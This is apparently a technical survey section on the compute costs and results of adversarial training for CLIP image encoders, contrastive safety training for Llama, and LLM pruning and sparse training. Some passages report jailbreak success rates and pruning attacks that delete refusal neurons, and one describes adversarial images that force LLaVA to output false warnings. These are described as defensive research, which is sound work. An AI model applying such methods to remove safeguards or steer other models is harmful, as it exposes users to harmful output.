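Here φ is the encoder being trained, φ_0 the original, x the image and z its altered version. Since the vectors for ordinary images barely change, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing chat model without retraining the rest.

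Both methods used ten attack steps and two passes over ImageNet, which Schlarmann and colleagues put at 0.2% of the compute for training CLIP. The compute rule gives a similar figure, 0.15%, because the fine-tuning covers 0.02% as many images as CLIP's training and a ten-step attack multiplies the compute per image by 7.7. The table gives average accuracy on 13 datasets that neither method trained on.

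| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Attacked, ε = 2/255 | Attacked, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE lost less ordinary accuracy than TeCoA at the same training strength, though it still lost 6 to 12 points. It gave better protection against attackers who wanted a particular output. Schlarmann and colleagues altered images to make LLaVA, an open chat model built on CLIP, produce exact sentences, such as a false warning of a market crash. All 150 attempts worked with the original encoder, and none worked with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

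Measured times vary much more than the 0.2% figure suggests. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which fine-tunes CLIP with detailed captions instead of category names, reports 10 GPU-hours for the smaller ViT-B/16 and 576 for ViT-L/14. The larger encoder needs only about five times as much arithmetic per image, so the two runs probably differed in other ways. Writing the captions with an 8-billion-parameter model took another 480 GPU-hours.

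### How an inner attack multiplies the contrastive bill

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP's original contrastive loss to fine-tune the model's image encoder on a million captioned images from the web. They searched for adversarial alterations to all the images in a batch at once. On 14 datasets, their method did better than earlier fine-tuning methods, although they never trained the encoder on classification. More web data steadily improved the results, but they stopped at a million pairs to limit training time.

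Unlike TeCoA and FARE, the joint search needs the vectors of the whole batch at every attack step, because when each caption has to pick out its photograph, a change to one image affects the loss for all the others. If the batch is too large to process at once, gradient caching has to run at every step. This raises the computation per step from 4NT to 6NT, and the total for k steps from (4k + 6)NT to (6k + 8)NT.

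The table applies this to the image encoder of ViT-L/14 over the whole of CLIP's pretraining, at the GPU speed and price assumed earlier.

| Attack on every image | FLOPs without caching | FLOPs with caching | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10^21 | 8.0 × 10^21 | $24,000–33,000 |
| 2 steps | 1.4 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^22 | $57,000–82,000 |
| 10 steps | 4.6 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^22 | $188,000–278,000 |

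With caching, ten attack steps multiply the original compute by 11 instead of 8. The sigmoid loss would avoid this increase if the text encoder were frozen, as it was for Xing and colleagues. Each image's loss would then depend only on its own vector and the fixed caption vectors, so a developer could attack a few images at a time. None of the robust CLIP models described here uses the sigmoid loss, and it is unknown whether a model trained this way would be as robust.

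### Adversarial image-text pretraining

*Double Visual Defense* puts the extra compute for adversarial training at five to ten times the ordinary amount, and gives this as the reason earlier work only fine-tuned CLIP. Its own model, ΔCLIP, needed less because most of its training used small images and weak attacks, as in the adversarial pretraining of image classifiers:

1. 5.12 billion images at 112 × 112 pixels, with a two-step attack.
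2. 512 million images at 224 × 224 pixels, with a three-step attack.
3. 128 million images at 336 × 336 pixels, with a four-step attack.

The image encoder has about 630 million parameters, so by the (4k + 6)NT rule the three stages take 5.4 × 10^21 FLOPs. That is 2.7 times the compute for ordinary training on the same images and less than 1% of the language-model baseline. Ten steps on full-sized images throughout would have taken 18 times as much. The run lasted about a week on a TPU v4-512, which has 256 chips, or roughly 43,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $86,000.

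| Image encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | Car models | Car models, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

The attacks used ε = 4/255. ΔCLIP was far more robust than the fine-tuned encoders on most datasets and lost little accuracy on unaltered images. It did poorly on satellite photographs, where its accuracy was 38% on unaltered images and 5% under attack. The comparison favours ΔCLIP because its encoder is about twice as large as the others, takes larger images, and was trained on a different dataset with extra machine-written captions, so some of its advantage would probably remain without adversarial training.

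Other developers can reuse a robust encoder instead of training their own. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built LLaVA models on the encoders that Wang and colleagues had pretrained with attacks. Under strong attacks, these models answered 11.7% more questions about images correctly than models with fine-tuned encoders such as FARE's. Malik and colleagues conclude that image-text pretraining matters more than scale alone, but their initial comparison of encoders doesn't fully separate the two, because the encoders without image-text pretraining were also trained on much less data.

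That comparison can itself save compute. It involves training a single matrix to map each encoder's vectors to CLIP's, then measuring accuracy under attack. The encoders that did well also worked well in LLaVA, so a developer can reject a poor one before starting a full training run.

A robust encoder also seems necessary for later adversarial training of the chat model. When Malik and colleagues attacked images while training LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the model got worse on both attacked and unaltered images. With a robust encoder, the same training raised accuracy under attack by another 4.3%. *Double Visual Defense* reports the same pattern, with a complete collapse for ordinary CLIP. The additional stage took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs, or 1,150 GPU-hours.

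*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains a robust text encoder for CLIP but leaves out the largest image encoders for lack of compute.

### Contrastive training for language-model safety

A language model's internal vectors also differ between harmful and harmless requests, and a contrastive loss can increase that difference. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, built on circuit breakers, an earlier defence that moves the vectors for harmful requests away from their original positions, so that the model produces a refusal or nonsense. They used a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

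harmful loss = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m_h)

harmless loss = max(0, d(b′, b) − d(b′, c) + m_b)

Here h and b are the original model's vectors for a harmful and a harmless example, h′ and b′ are the new model's, and c is the average of the new harmful vectors in the batch. The harmful loss reaches zero when h′ is closer to c than to h by a margin m_h. The harmless loss keeps b′ near b and away from c. A third term keeps the new model's predictions on harmless text close to the original model's.

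The method compares each example with its own old vector and one average, so it doesn't need a B × B table or a large batch. Simko and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on Llama 3 8B for 1,100 updates with batches of 16.

One version adds an inner attack to produce hard negatives. It trains a small linear module instead of searching separately for each example. The module changes the activations at one randomly chosen layer so that the model gives harmful answers. Training replaces the module every 30 updates and adjusts it every other update in between. This run took up to 12 hours on one H200, or up to $24 at $2 per GPU-hour. If the examples averaged 512 tokens, training without the attack should take about 2 GPU-hours by the compute rule, so the attack and general overheads probably account for most of the time.

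The table shows attack success rates. REINFORCE-GCG is a stronger version of GCG that uses reinforcement learning. The embedding attack counts as successful if any of six settings works, and the last two columns give its success rates as scored by two judge models.

| Llama 3 8B | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Embedding attack, HarmBench judge | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
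| No added defence | 31% | 53% | 100% | 90% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 14% | 90% | 29% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 0% | 66% | 12% |
| Triplet loss with inner attack | 0% | 4% | 76% | 5% |

The triplet loss was better than circuit breakers on every measure, but the benefit of the inner attack is doubtful. The fall from 12% to 5% is three requests out of 41, and the figure rose under the other judge. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge is too strict, because it often counts answers as harmful when they begin by complying and then turn into nonsense.

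The defence had little effect on ability. With the inner attack, the MMLU score fell from 63.7% to 63.4% and the GSM8K score from 75.4% to 74.9%. These tests don't measure over-refusal, and the table doesn't include attacks that reword the request, which were CAT's weak point. Mistral 7B remained easier to attack than Llama after the same training.

As with CAT, testing took more compute than training. Each REINFORCE-GCG attack used 2 GPU-hours, so one test on 80 requests took 160 GPU-hours, about 13 times as many as the longest training run. This is why Simko and colleagues used only 80 requests. The whole project took about 2,000 GPU-hours, mostly for experiments and tests, with very little for training the final model.

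## Pruning a model that is already trained

Adversarial training adds compute to make a model behave better. A developer who prunes a model usually wants to use compute once so that the model needs less memory and time whenever it runs. The work has five steps:

1. Choose a pattern for the zeros.
2. Score the weights, or groups of weights, by how much the model's output would change without them.
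3. Remove the ones with the lowest scores.
4. If quality has dropped too far, retrain the weights that remain.
5. Measure speed and quality on the hardware and software that will run the model.

### Patterns of zeros

Unstructured sparsity lets the developer remove any weight, leaving zeros scattered through the model. This usually preserves quality best, because useless weights can be anywhere. However, GPUs gain nothing from scattered zeros without special software. *UnionSparse* (2026) describes one such program, Flash-LLM, which reduces memory traffic by loading only the non-zero weights but saves no arithmetic because it still does the full dense multiplication.

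The 2:4 sparsity pattern allows at most two non-zero weights in each group of four adjacent weights. Since the Ampere generation of 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have had circuits that skip these zeros, which in theory doubles the speed of matrix multiplication.

Removing whole units, such as neurons, attention heads or layers, leaves a smaller ordinary model that runs faster on any hardware. It also does more damage than removing individual weights, because each unit contains some useful weights. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) measures the damage in perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. With the best of six methods, removing a quarter of Qwen3-8B raised its perplexity from 9.7 to 13.5. Perplexity rose less in the larger Qwen3-32B, from 7.6 to 9.1.

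### Why 50% zeros do not halve memory

A pruned model has to store the positions of its remaining weights. In the 2:4 pattern, each kept weight needs 2 bits to record its place in its group of four, which averages 1 bit per original weight. If the zeros are scattered, the model can store a map with 1 bit per original weight, which takes the same space, or a position number for each kept weight, which takes far more. The table gives the bits per original weight when half the weights are zero.

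| Precision of each weight | No zeros | 2:4, or scattered with a 1-bit map | Scattered, with 16-bit position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| 8-bit | 8 | 5 | 12 |
| 4-bit | 4 | 3 | 10 |

The memory saving shrinks from 44% at 16 bits to 25% at 4 bits because the positions of the remaining weights take the same space at every precision. Developers also tend to leave some parts of the model unpruned, which reduces the saving further. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) measured a 2:4 version of Llama 3.1 8B at 9.3 GiB, or 62% of the original 15.0 GiB. This is higher than the 56% in the table above because the embedding and output matrices, which hold about a billion weights, were not pruned.

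### Why 50% zeros do not halve time

Qin found that 2:4 sparsity made the main matrix multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times faster on three generations of Nvidia GPU. A whole model speeds up less, because attention and other operations take as long as before. *ProxSparse* (2025) reports a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.35 times for the multiplications and 1.26 times for Mistral 7B as a whole.

Qin also ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The 8-bit versions use quantisation, which rounds numbers to a lower precision.

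| Version | Weights, GiB | Prompt tokens read per second | Tokens generated per second, 1 request | Tokens generated per second, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 15.0 | 41,400 | 136 | 6,424 |
| 16-bit, 2:4 | 9.3 | 40,700 | 115 | 6,477 |
| 8-bit, dense | 8.5 | 58,900 | 198 | 8,556 |
| 8-bit, 2:4 | 6.1 | 74,600 | 234 | 9,914 |

At 16 bits, pruning made the model no faster, partly because vLLM's code for 2:4 multiplication was much slower than Nvidia's. Rounding the dense model to 8 bits made it smaller and faster than pruning did, and required no retraining. Pruning was useful only when added to 8-bit rounding, where it made reading prompts 27% faster and generating text for 64 requests 16% faster.

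Rounding also does less damage than pruning for the same memory. If the weights follow a normal distribution and the developer drops the two smallest in magnitude from every four, the dropped weights account for 13% of the sum of squares. The relative error is therefore √0.13, or 36%, however precisely the model stores the rest. Rounding every weight to 8 bits instead gives an error of 0.6%. Qin therefore recommends lowering the precision first and adding 2:4 sparsity only at the lowest precision the GPU supports for language models, which is 8 bits on the H100.

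Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs also support 4-bit arithmetic, but their 4-bit sparse mode requires the developer to remove weights in neighbouring pairs. This is stricter than the ordinary 2:4 pattern, so a model already retrained for that pattern can't use the 4-bit sparse mode.

Limited software support is another obstacle. vLLM removed its 2:4 code in March 2026 because of a "lack of hardware support and user interest", according to *What is LLM Compressor?*, the documentation for its compression tool. A developer who wants the speeds in the table now needs an older version of vLLM or custom code.

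### SparseGPT and Wanda

One-shot pruning removes weights in a single pass, without retraining. The two standard methods, both from 2023, run a small set of sample texts (often 128) through the model and record the inputs X to each layer.

SparseGPT, by Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh, estimates how much a layer's output would change if it removed a weight and adjusted the others to compensate. For a weight w_m, the estimated error and the adjustment to the layer's other weights are:

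error = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

adjustment = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) × (column m of H⁻¹)

where H = XᵀX records how strongly the inputs vary together. Suppose two inputs to a neuron are nearly always equal and have weights of 0.3 and 0.5. SparseGPT can set the first weight to zero and raise the second to 0.8, and the output hardly changes. It works through a weight matrix column by column and makes its corrections only in the columns it hasn't reached yet.

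Wanda, by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, skips the corrections and scores each weight by its size times the size of its input:

score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the size of its input. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20 scores 2, so Wanda would keep the smaller weight.

Neither method needs gradients or optimiser state, which take up most of the memory in full fine-tuning. For the widest layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with 14,336 inputs, H takes about 0.8 GB at 4 bytes per number. Wanda needs only the magnitude of each of those inputs.

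Pruning is also fast. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), SparseGPT pruned models of 175 and 176 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours, and a later version of Wanda prunes a 7-billion-parameter model in under 10 minutes on one H100. In *F-WANDA* (2026), Mishra adds one backward pass to Wanda to decide how many weights each neuron should keep. With half the weights of Llama 2 7B set to zero in no fixed pattern, F-WANDA beat SparseGPT by 1.1 points on MMLU and took a third of the time.

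### One-shot results on current models

In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) tested 2:4 pruning on two reasoning models, changing only the feed-forward blocks. The scores are averages over tests of competition mathematics, science, instruction-following and programming.

| Method | Zeros in feed-forward blocks | Qwen3-32B | Seed-OSS-36B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.7 | 73.9 |
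| Wanda | 50% | 19.0 | 9.9 |
| SparseGPT | 50% | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| SpenseGPT+ | 37.5% | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| SpenseGPT+ | 25% | 70.8 | 73.1 |

Wanda roughly matched SparseGPT in 2023 tests, but it ruined both of these models. SpenseGPT+ limits the damage by pruning less. To reach 25% sparsity, it applies the 2:4 pattern to half of the neurons in each feed-forward block and leaves the other half dense. It chooses the dense neurons using a score like Wanda's, then groups the neurons so that standard software can run the sparse and dense parts separately. The models generated text up to 1.2 times faster with 8-bit numbers on Nvidia's B200.

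Some losses don't show in the averages. At 25% zeros, Qwen's programming score fell from 60.2 to 57.7 and its instruction-following score from 85.5 to 81.8, while its mathematics score rose slightly. The method also depends heavily on moving the dense neurons to the end of the matrix before pruning. When Lee and colleagues kept the same neurons dense but left them in place, Qwen's average dropped from 70.8 to 28.5. They explain that SparseGPT needs later columns to absorb its corrections, but that can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary SparseGPT keeps no dense columns and still scored 60.3.

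Better corrections alone seem to help little. *OPTIMA* (2025) replaces SparseGPT's approximate correction with an optimal one. On Qwen2.5 14B, this lowered perplexity from 9.0 to 8.8 but left average accuracy at about 62%.

Pruning harms smaller models more. When Qin used SparseGPT to apply the 2:4 pattern to all the main weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, including those in attention, the model's GSM8K score fell from 55% to 3%, so it would need retraining to be useful.

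### Recovery training

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, compared pruning a trained model with training a sparse one from scratch. They trained three image models on 16 billion images each, then pruned them gradually while training for another 5.6% of the original budget. Training a sparse model from scratch to the same quality at 50% sparsity would have taken 4.4 to 4.9 times as much data as this extra stage. The advantage disappears if the dense model doesn't exist yet, because the developer then has to do the pretraining as well.

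Their experiments also show how much capacity a model loses to pruning. A model with 50% scattered zeros performs like a dense one with about 1.6 times as many weights as it has left. An 8-billion-parameter model pruned to 4 billion would therefore perform like a dense model of 6.4 billion, which is worse than the original. With the 2:4 pattern, the factor is 1.56, equivalent to 6.2 billion. These estimates come from small language models, with at most 85 million non-zero weights in the main experiments, but the image models gave almost the same factor.

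Later projects retrained language models on much less than 5% of their pretraining data. Red Hat's post on Sparse Llama (2025) describes pruning Llama 3.1 8B to the 2:4 pattern with SparseGPT and retraining it on 13 billion tokens, or 0.09% of its pretraining data. The run took 26 hours on 32 H100s, or 832 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Red Hat reports that Sparse Llama kept 98.4% of the original dense model's average score on six tests. That average includes a rise on GSM8K from 50.7% to 56.3%, probably because the new training data included a lot of mathematics. On the other five tests, Sparse Llama kept 96.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 65.4% to 60.6%. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, programming or chat, it did about as well as the dense model.

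Qin retrained the same model on only 1 billion tokens of educational web text. The table compares the results with 8-bit numbers.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.4 | 55% |
| 2:4, no retraining | 17.8 | 3% |
| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens (Qin) | 8.3 | 31% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens (Sparse Llama) | 8.2 | 63% |

The two retrained models have about the same perplexity, but one solves half as many problems as the other. The two runs used different data, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gap. Perplexity recovers early in retraining and is a poor measure of reasoning, so a developer should decide when to stop by testing the model on the tasks it will do.

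In both runs, the pattern of zeros stayed fixed during retraining. *CAST* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets it change. Every ten updates, the method picks the two smallest weights in each group of four and pulls them towards zero, gently at first and more strongly as training continues. A weight that turns out to be useful can grow back, so that the method no longer picks it. With 2% of the original pretraining tokens, a 2:4 version of Llama 2 7B came within 0.09 of the dense model's perplexity and slightly exceeded its average accuracy.

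Models that have lost whole units can be harder to repair. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a public version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed. The model's developers retrained it on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original, but it did not regain the original's reasoning ability. *ShortOPD* (2026) gets better results on Qwen3 models by training the pruned model on answers it generates itself, using the original model's predictions on those answers as a guide. Early in training, these answers tend to become repetitive, so the method starts with short ones to save compute.

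### Pruning or training a smaller model

A developer who wants a smaller model could also train one from scratch. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it and retrained the rest on 50 billion. They compared the result with models that started from random weights and had the same final size or pattern of zeros. The figures are average accuracy on eight tests.

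| What they removed | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Neurons and model width (Minitron) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Neurons and attention heads (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Weights, 2:4 (SparseGPT) | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Scattered weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

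When Xu and colleagues had a trained model and 50 billion tokens available, pruning always gave better results, but its advantage nearly disappeared when they removed 81% of the model.

They conclude that when pruning and training from scratch get the same total number of tokens, pruning keeps its advantage only if it removes individual weights. But in their results, FLAP beat training from scratch even though it removes whole units, while SparseGPT's 2:4 version did not. The two approaches also use different amounts of compute for the same number of tokens. By the 6NT rule, training a dense 4.5-billion-parameter model on all 250 billion tokens takes 38% fewer FLOPs than training the larger model first and then pruning it.

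### When pruning pays for itself

Recovery training on 5% of the budget for the 8-billion-parameter baseline takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, or about 73,000 GPU-hours. Generating one token takes about 2N, or 1.6 × 10^10. If pruning really halved this, each token would save 8 × 10^9 FLOPs, and the training would pay for itself after:

(3.6 × 10^22) / (8 × 10^9) = 4.5 × 10^12 tokens

For a recovery run of R FLOPs and a model that becomes s times faster, the general formula is:

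break-even tokens = R / [2N × (1 − 1/s)]

The table uses the 1.26-fold speed-up from *ProxSparse* and the 1.16-fold speed-up that Qin measured for 64 requests at 8 bits. It converts Sparse Llama's 832 GPU-hours to FLOPs at the rate assumed throughout, which Qin's dense 8-bit model also ran at.

| Speed-up | Recovery with 5% of pretraining | Recovery as for Sparse Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.5 trillion tokens | 51 billion tokens |
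| 1.26× | 11 trillion | 120 billion |
| 1.16× | 16 trillion | 190 billion |
| None | never | never |

At Qin's measured speed, 100 H100s would need about six months to generate 16 trillion tokens but two days to generate 190 billion. The length of the recovery run therefore matters far more than the exact speed-up, as long as pruning does speed up the model. One-shot pruning recovers its compute sooner. SpenseGPT+ took 1.9 hours on one B200 to prune Qwen3-32B, and a 1.2-fold speed-up would save that much GPU time after about 11 hours of serving on the same GPU.

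These figures exclude engineering time, any loss of quality, and the benefit of lower memory use, which can matter more than speed if it lets a model fit on a less expensive GPU.

### Effects on safety training

Pruning can undo a model's safety training. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) start from earlier findings that refusals can depend on a small number of neurons. An attacker who has the weights can find and delete those neurons, leaving a model that complies with harmful requests. *Mask2Shield* (2026) studies a defence against the same kind of attacker.

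Dashtbani and Dmitrienko use pruning to defend models against pruning attacks. During fine-tuning, they gradually remove the neurons on which refusals depend and train the model to refuse using the remaining ones. Across four models, this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90% and largely preserved general ability. An attacker who has the weights could still try to fine-tune the refusals away. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) also treats pruning as a way to make models safer and more robust.

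These experiments involve neurons chosen for their role in safety. A developer who prunes for speed instead chooses weights by their effect on sample texts, which could accidentally damage refusals. If the samples contain no harmful requests, neurons that respond only to such requests will have small outputs, and Wanda will give low scores to the weights applied to those outputs. Adding harmful requests and refusals to the samples would take almost no extra compute, but its benefit needs testing.

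None of the speed and quality results from Qin, Lee and colleagues or Red Hat include a test with harmful requests. Sparse Llama avoids part of the problem because it starts from the base version of Llama 3.1, so safety training can come after pruning. With a chat model, recovery training could also weaken refusals, as later fine-tuning did in Tulu 3, so the pruned model needs its own attack and over-refusal tests. These tests matter even more for a model downloaded from a stranger, because *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) presents a practical attack that exploits the pruning step.

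## Training a sparse model from the start

A developer who prunes a finished model has already used the compute to train it densely. Training a sparse model from the start might take less compute. It might also produce a better small model than dense training does, or one that people can interpret more easily.

There are three main ways to place the zeros. A fixed pattern stays the same throughout training. Dynamic sparse training keeps the number of non-zero weights constant but regularly changes which weights are non-zero. With gradual removal, the model starts dense and loses weights during training.

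Because GPUs save no time on scattered zeros, most researchers only simulate the savings. They keep the full weight matrices and hold the unwanted weights at zero, which takes as much arithmetic as dense training, but report only the FLOPs that the non-zero weights would need.

### Lottery tickets

Interest in sparse training grew after Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. They proposed that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network, a "winning ticket", that could reach similar accuracy if trained alone for about as long. The procedure for finding one is slow:

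1. Train the dense network to the end.
2. Remove a share of the smallest weights, such as 20%.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their original random values and train again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is sparse enough.

Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds leaves 11% of the original weights and requires 11 full training runs. For the 8-billion-parameter baseline, that would cost about $32 million instead of $2.9 million. Even if GPUs could skip every removed weight, the runs would take 4.6 times as much compute as dense training. *The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) calls the procedure prohibitively expensive for current language models. It also can't save compute on a single model, because the developer must finish a dense run before learning which weights to keep.

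### Changing the pattern during training

Dynamic sparse training searches for a good sparsity pattern within a single run. Every hundred updates or so, the program removes the least important weights and activates the same number elsewhere. SET, an early method, chooses the new positions at random, while RigL chooses those with the largest gradients.

Both methods work poorly on language models, as Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*. They trace the problem to the Adam optimiser, which scales each update by running averages of past gradients. An established weight usually moves by less than the learning rate, α. A new weight has no history, so with Adam's standard settings its first step is

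α × (1 − 0.9) / √(1 − 0.999) = 3.16α

These large steps make the loss jump every time the pattern changes. The proposed fix, SMET, restarts Adam's step count for each new weight and raises that weight's learning rate gradually over ten updates. It also uses a higher learning rate for sparser models. The table gives perplexity for a 350-million-parameter model.

| Method | 50% zeros | 70% zeros | 80% zeros | 90% zeros |
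|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 22.9 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 27.4 |
| SET | 24.7 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| RigL | 25.8 | 27.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| SMET | 21.6 | 22.9 | 23.9 | 25.9 |

Without the fix, changing the pattern gave worse results than keeping it constant. The gradual start alone only brought SET level with the fixed pattern, at 22.5 for 50% zeros and 27.7 for 90%. The rest of SMET's lead came from adding the higher learning rate, which might also have helped the fixed pattern.

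A 1-billion-parameter SMET model reached a perplexity of 15.61 after 13 billion tokens, compared with 15.56 for a dense model. This is weaker evidence for sparse training than it looks. The dense runs were probably not as well tuned, since the smallest SMET model had a lower perplexity than its dense equivalent (33.4 compared with 34.1). The runs were also short, at 13 tokens per weight compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama 3.1 8B, and a model needs less capacity when it is trained on less data.

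SMET's clearest saving is in memory, because it stores gradients and Adam's averages only for non-zero weights. In the earlier 8-billion-parameter example, 90% sparsity would shrink these from 80 GB to about 8 GB, plus a little for the positions of the non-zero weights. Activations would still take the same amount of memory. Xiao and colleagues also tried removing weights in blocks to make the zeros easier for GPUs to skip. With a block size of 32, perplexity rose by about one point.

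### When to remove the weights

Frantar and colleagues studied gradual removal, starting a quarter of the way through training and stopping at three-quarters. They fitted the final loss to

L = (a_S(1 − S)^b_S + c_S) × (1/N)^b_N + (a_D/D)^b_D + c

where S is the sparsity, N the number of non-zero weights and D the amount of training data. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Sparsity appears only in the term for model size, so in this formula a given sparsity has the same effect as multiplying the number of weights by a fixed factor. That factor rises from the 1.6 given earlier for 50% sparsity to 2.2 at 75% and 2.6 at 87.5%.

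The formula also extends the earlier comparison between pruning trained image models and training sparse ones from scratch. The table adds higher sparsities, and its last column counts the data used for pretraining.

| Zeros | From scratch, relative to the pruning stage alone | From scratch, relative to pretraining plus pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4–4.9 times as much data | 0.23–0.25 times |
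| 75% | 4.0–4.3 times | 0.21–0.23 times |
| 87.5% | 2.5–2.7 times | 0.13–0.14 times |

Training a model at 50% sparsity from scratch would take about 4 billion images, compared with 0.9 billion to prune an existing model and 16.9 billion to pretrain a new model and then prune it. Pruning is therefore the better choice for developers who already have a checkpoint or would train one anyway.

The reversal shows that using 95% of the compute for dense training and 5% for pruning is a poor way to obtain a sparse model. This doesn't make dense training a waste, since the from-scratch schedule also begins with a dense model. Jin and colleagues looked for a better division by testing 80 combinations of schedule, sparsity and training length on language models. The best general choice was to use 25% of the compute for dense training, 50% for gradually removing weights and 25% for training the remaining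 weights. Using half of the compute for dense training gave worse results, especially at high sparsity.

They also found that the average number of weights over the whole run predicts the final loss. The formula is the usual one for dense models, with the average, N̄, in place of a fixed size:

L = A/N̄^α + B/D^β + E

Suppose a developer has 4.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, enough to train a dense 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and wants to finish with 4 billion weights. If each pruning step removes the same share of the remaining weights, the run looks like this:

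| Phase | Share of compute | Weights | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense training | 25% | 8 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Gradual removal | 50% | 8 billion falling to 4 billion, average 5.8 billion | 6.9 trillion |
| Training the remaining weights | 25% | 4 billion | 5.0 trillion |
| Whole run | 100% | average 5.5 billion | 14.4 trillion |

The finished model has 4 billion weights and should perform like a dense one with 5.5 billion trained on the same 14.4 trillion tokens. Both runs take the same theoretical compute, so the developer gets a model with 28% fewer weights but saves no compute on training. The dense model is 1.4 times as large, a smaller factor than the 1.6 from Frantar and colleagues.

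In a larger-scale test, Jin and colleagues pruned a 1.14-billion-parameter model to 50% sparsity and compared it with a dense model whose size matched the pruned model's average size during training. The two had almost identical losses and average accuracies of 42.42% and 42.45% on reasoning and language tests, although the dense model had 1.34 times as many weights at the end.

On current GPUs, where the zeros are simulated, every token in the example passes through all 8 billion weights, so the run takes 6.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, 44% more than training the dense 5.5-billion-parameter model.

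The savings after training also depend on whether the hardware can skip zeros. Jin and colleagues calculate the lifetime compute for a model that will process 100 trillion tokens in use. The best dense option has 23.5 billion weights and needs 8.1 × 10^24 FLOPs. An 80% sparse model with 14 billion non-zero weights would need 5.6 × 10^24, a saving of 31%. But that model starts with 70 billion weights, and if the hardware can't skip the zeros, its lifetime total is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, 2.6 times the dense model's.

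Sparse training makes more sense when the final model must be small and the developer can train it for a long time. Frantar and colleagues compared dense and sparse language models with equal training compute and equal numbers of non-zero weights. They measured run length against the compute-optimal length, which is about 20 tokens per weight. If GPUs could skip zeros during training, 50% sparsity would become the best choice at nearly three times that length. If they could not, the run would have to be about 70 times that length. Llama 3.1 8B was trained for about 94 times the compute-optimal length, so some current models may already be past both thresholds. However, these estimates come from a formula based mostly on much smaller models, so applying it to a model with 8 billion weights is a large extrapolation.

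### Training repeatedly on limited data

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, report a larger saving when the developer runs out of new text. In 500 training runs, they repeated datasets of up to 2.6 billion tokens as many as 16 times. Repeated text teaches a model less each time, and they estimate the equivalent amount of new text as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* measures how slowly the benefit fades. They found that R* was 4.4 for dense models and 6.9 at 50% sparsity. After eight passes, a dense model has therefore learned as much as it would from 4.5 new datasets of the same size, and a sparse model as much as from 5.4.

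They estimate that dynamic sparse training could match the best possible dense model with 8 to 10 times fewer training FLOPs. With 1.3 billion unique tokens, the sparse model would have 0.68 billion non-zero weights and the dense one 2.6 billion. The factor of 8 includes only the FLOPs for non-zero weights, and at the 60% sparsity they recommend for this dataset, including those for the zeros would reduce it to about 3.

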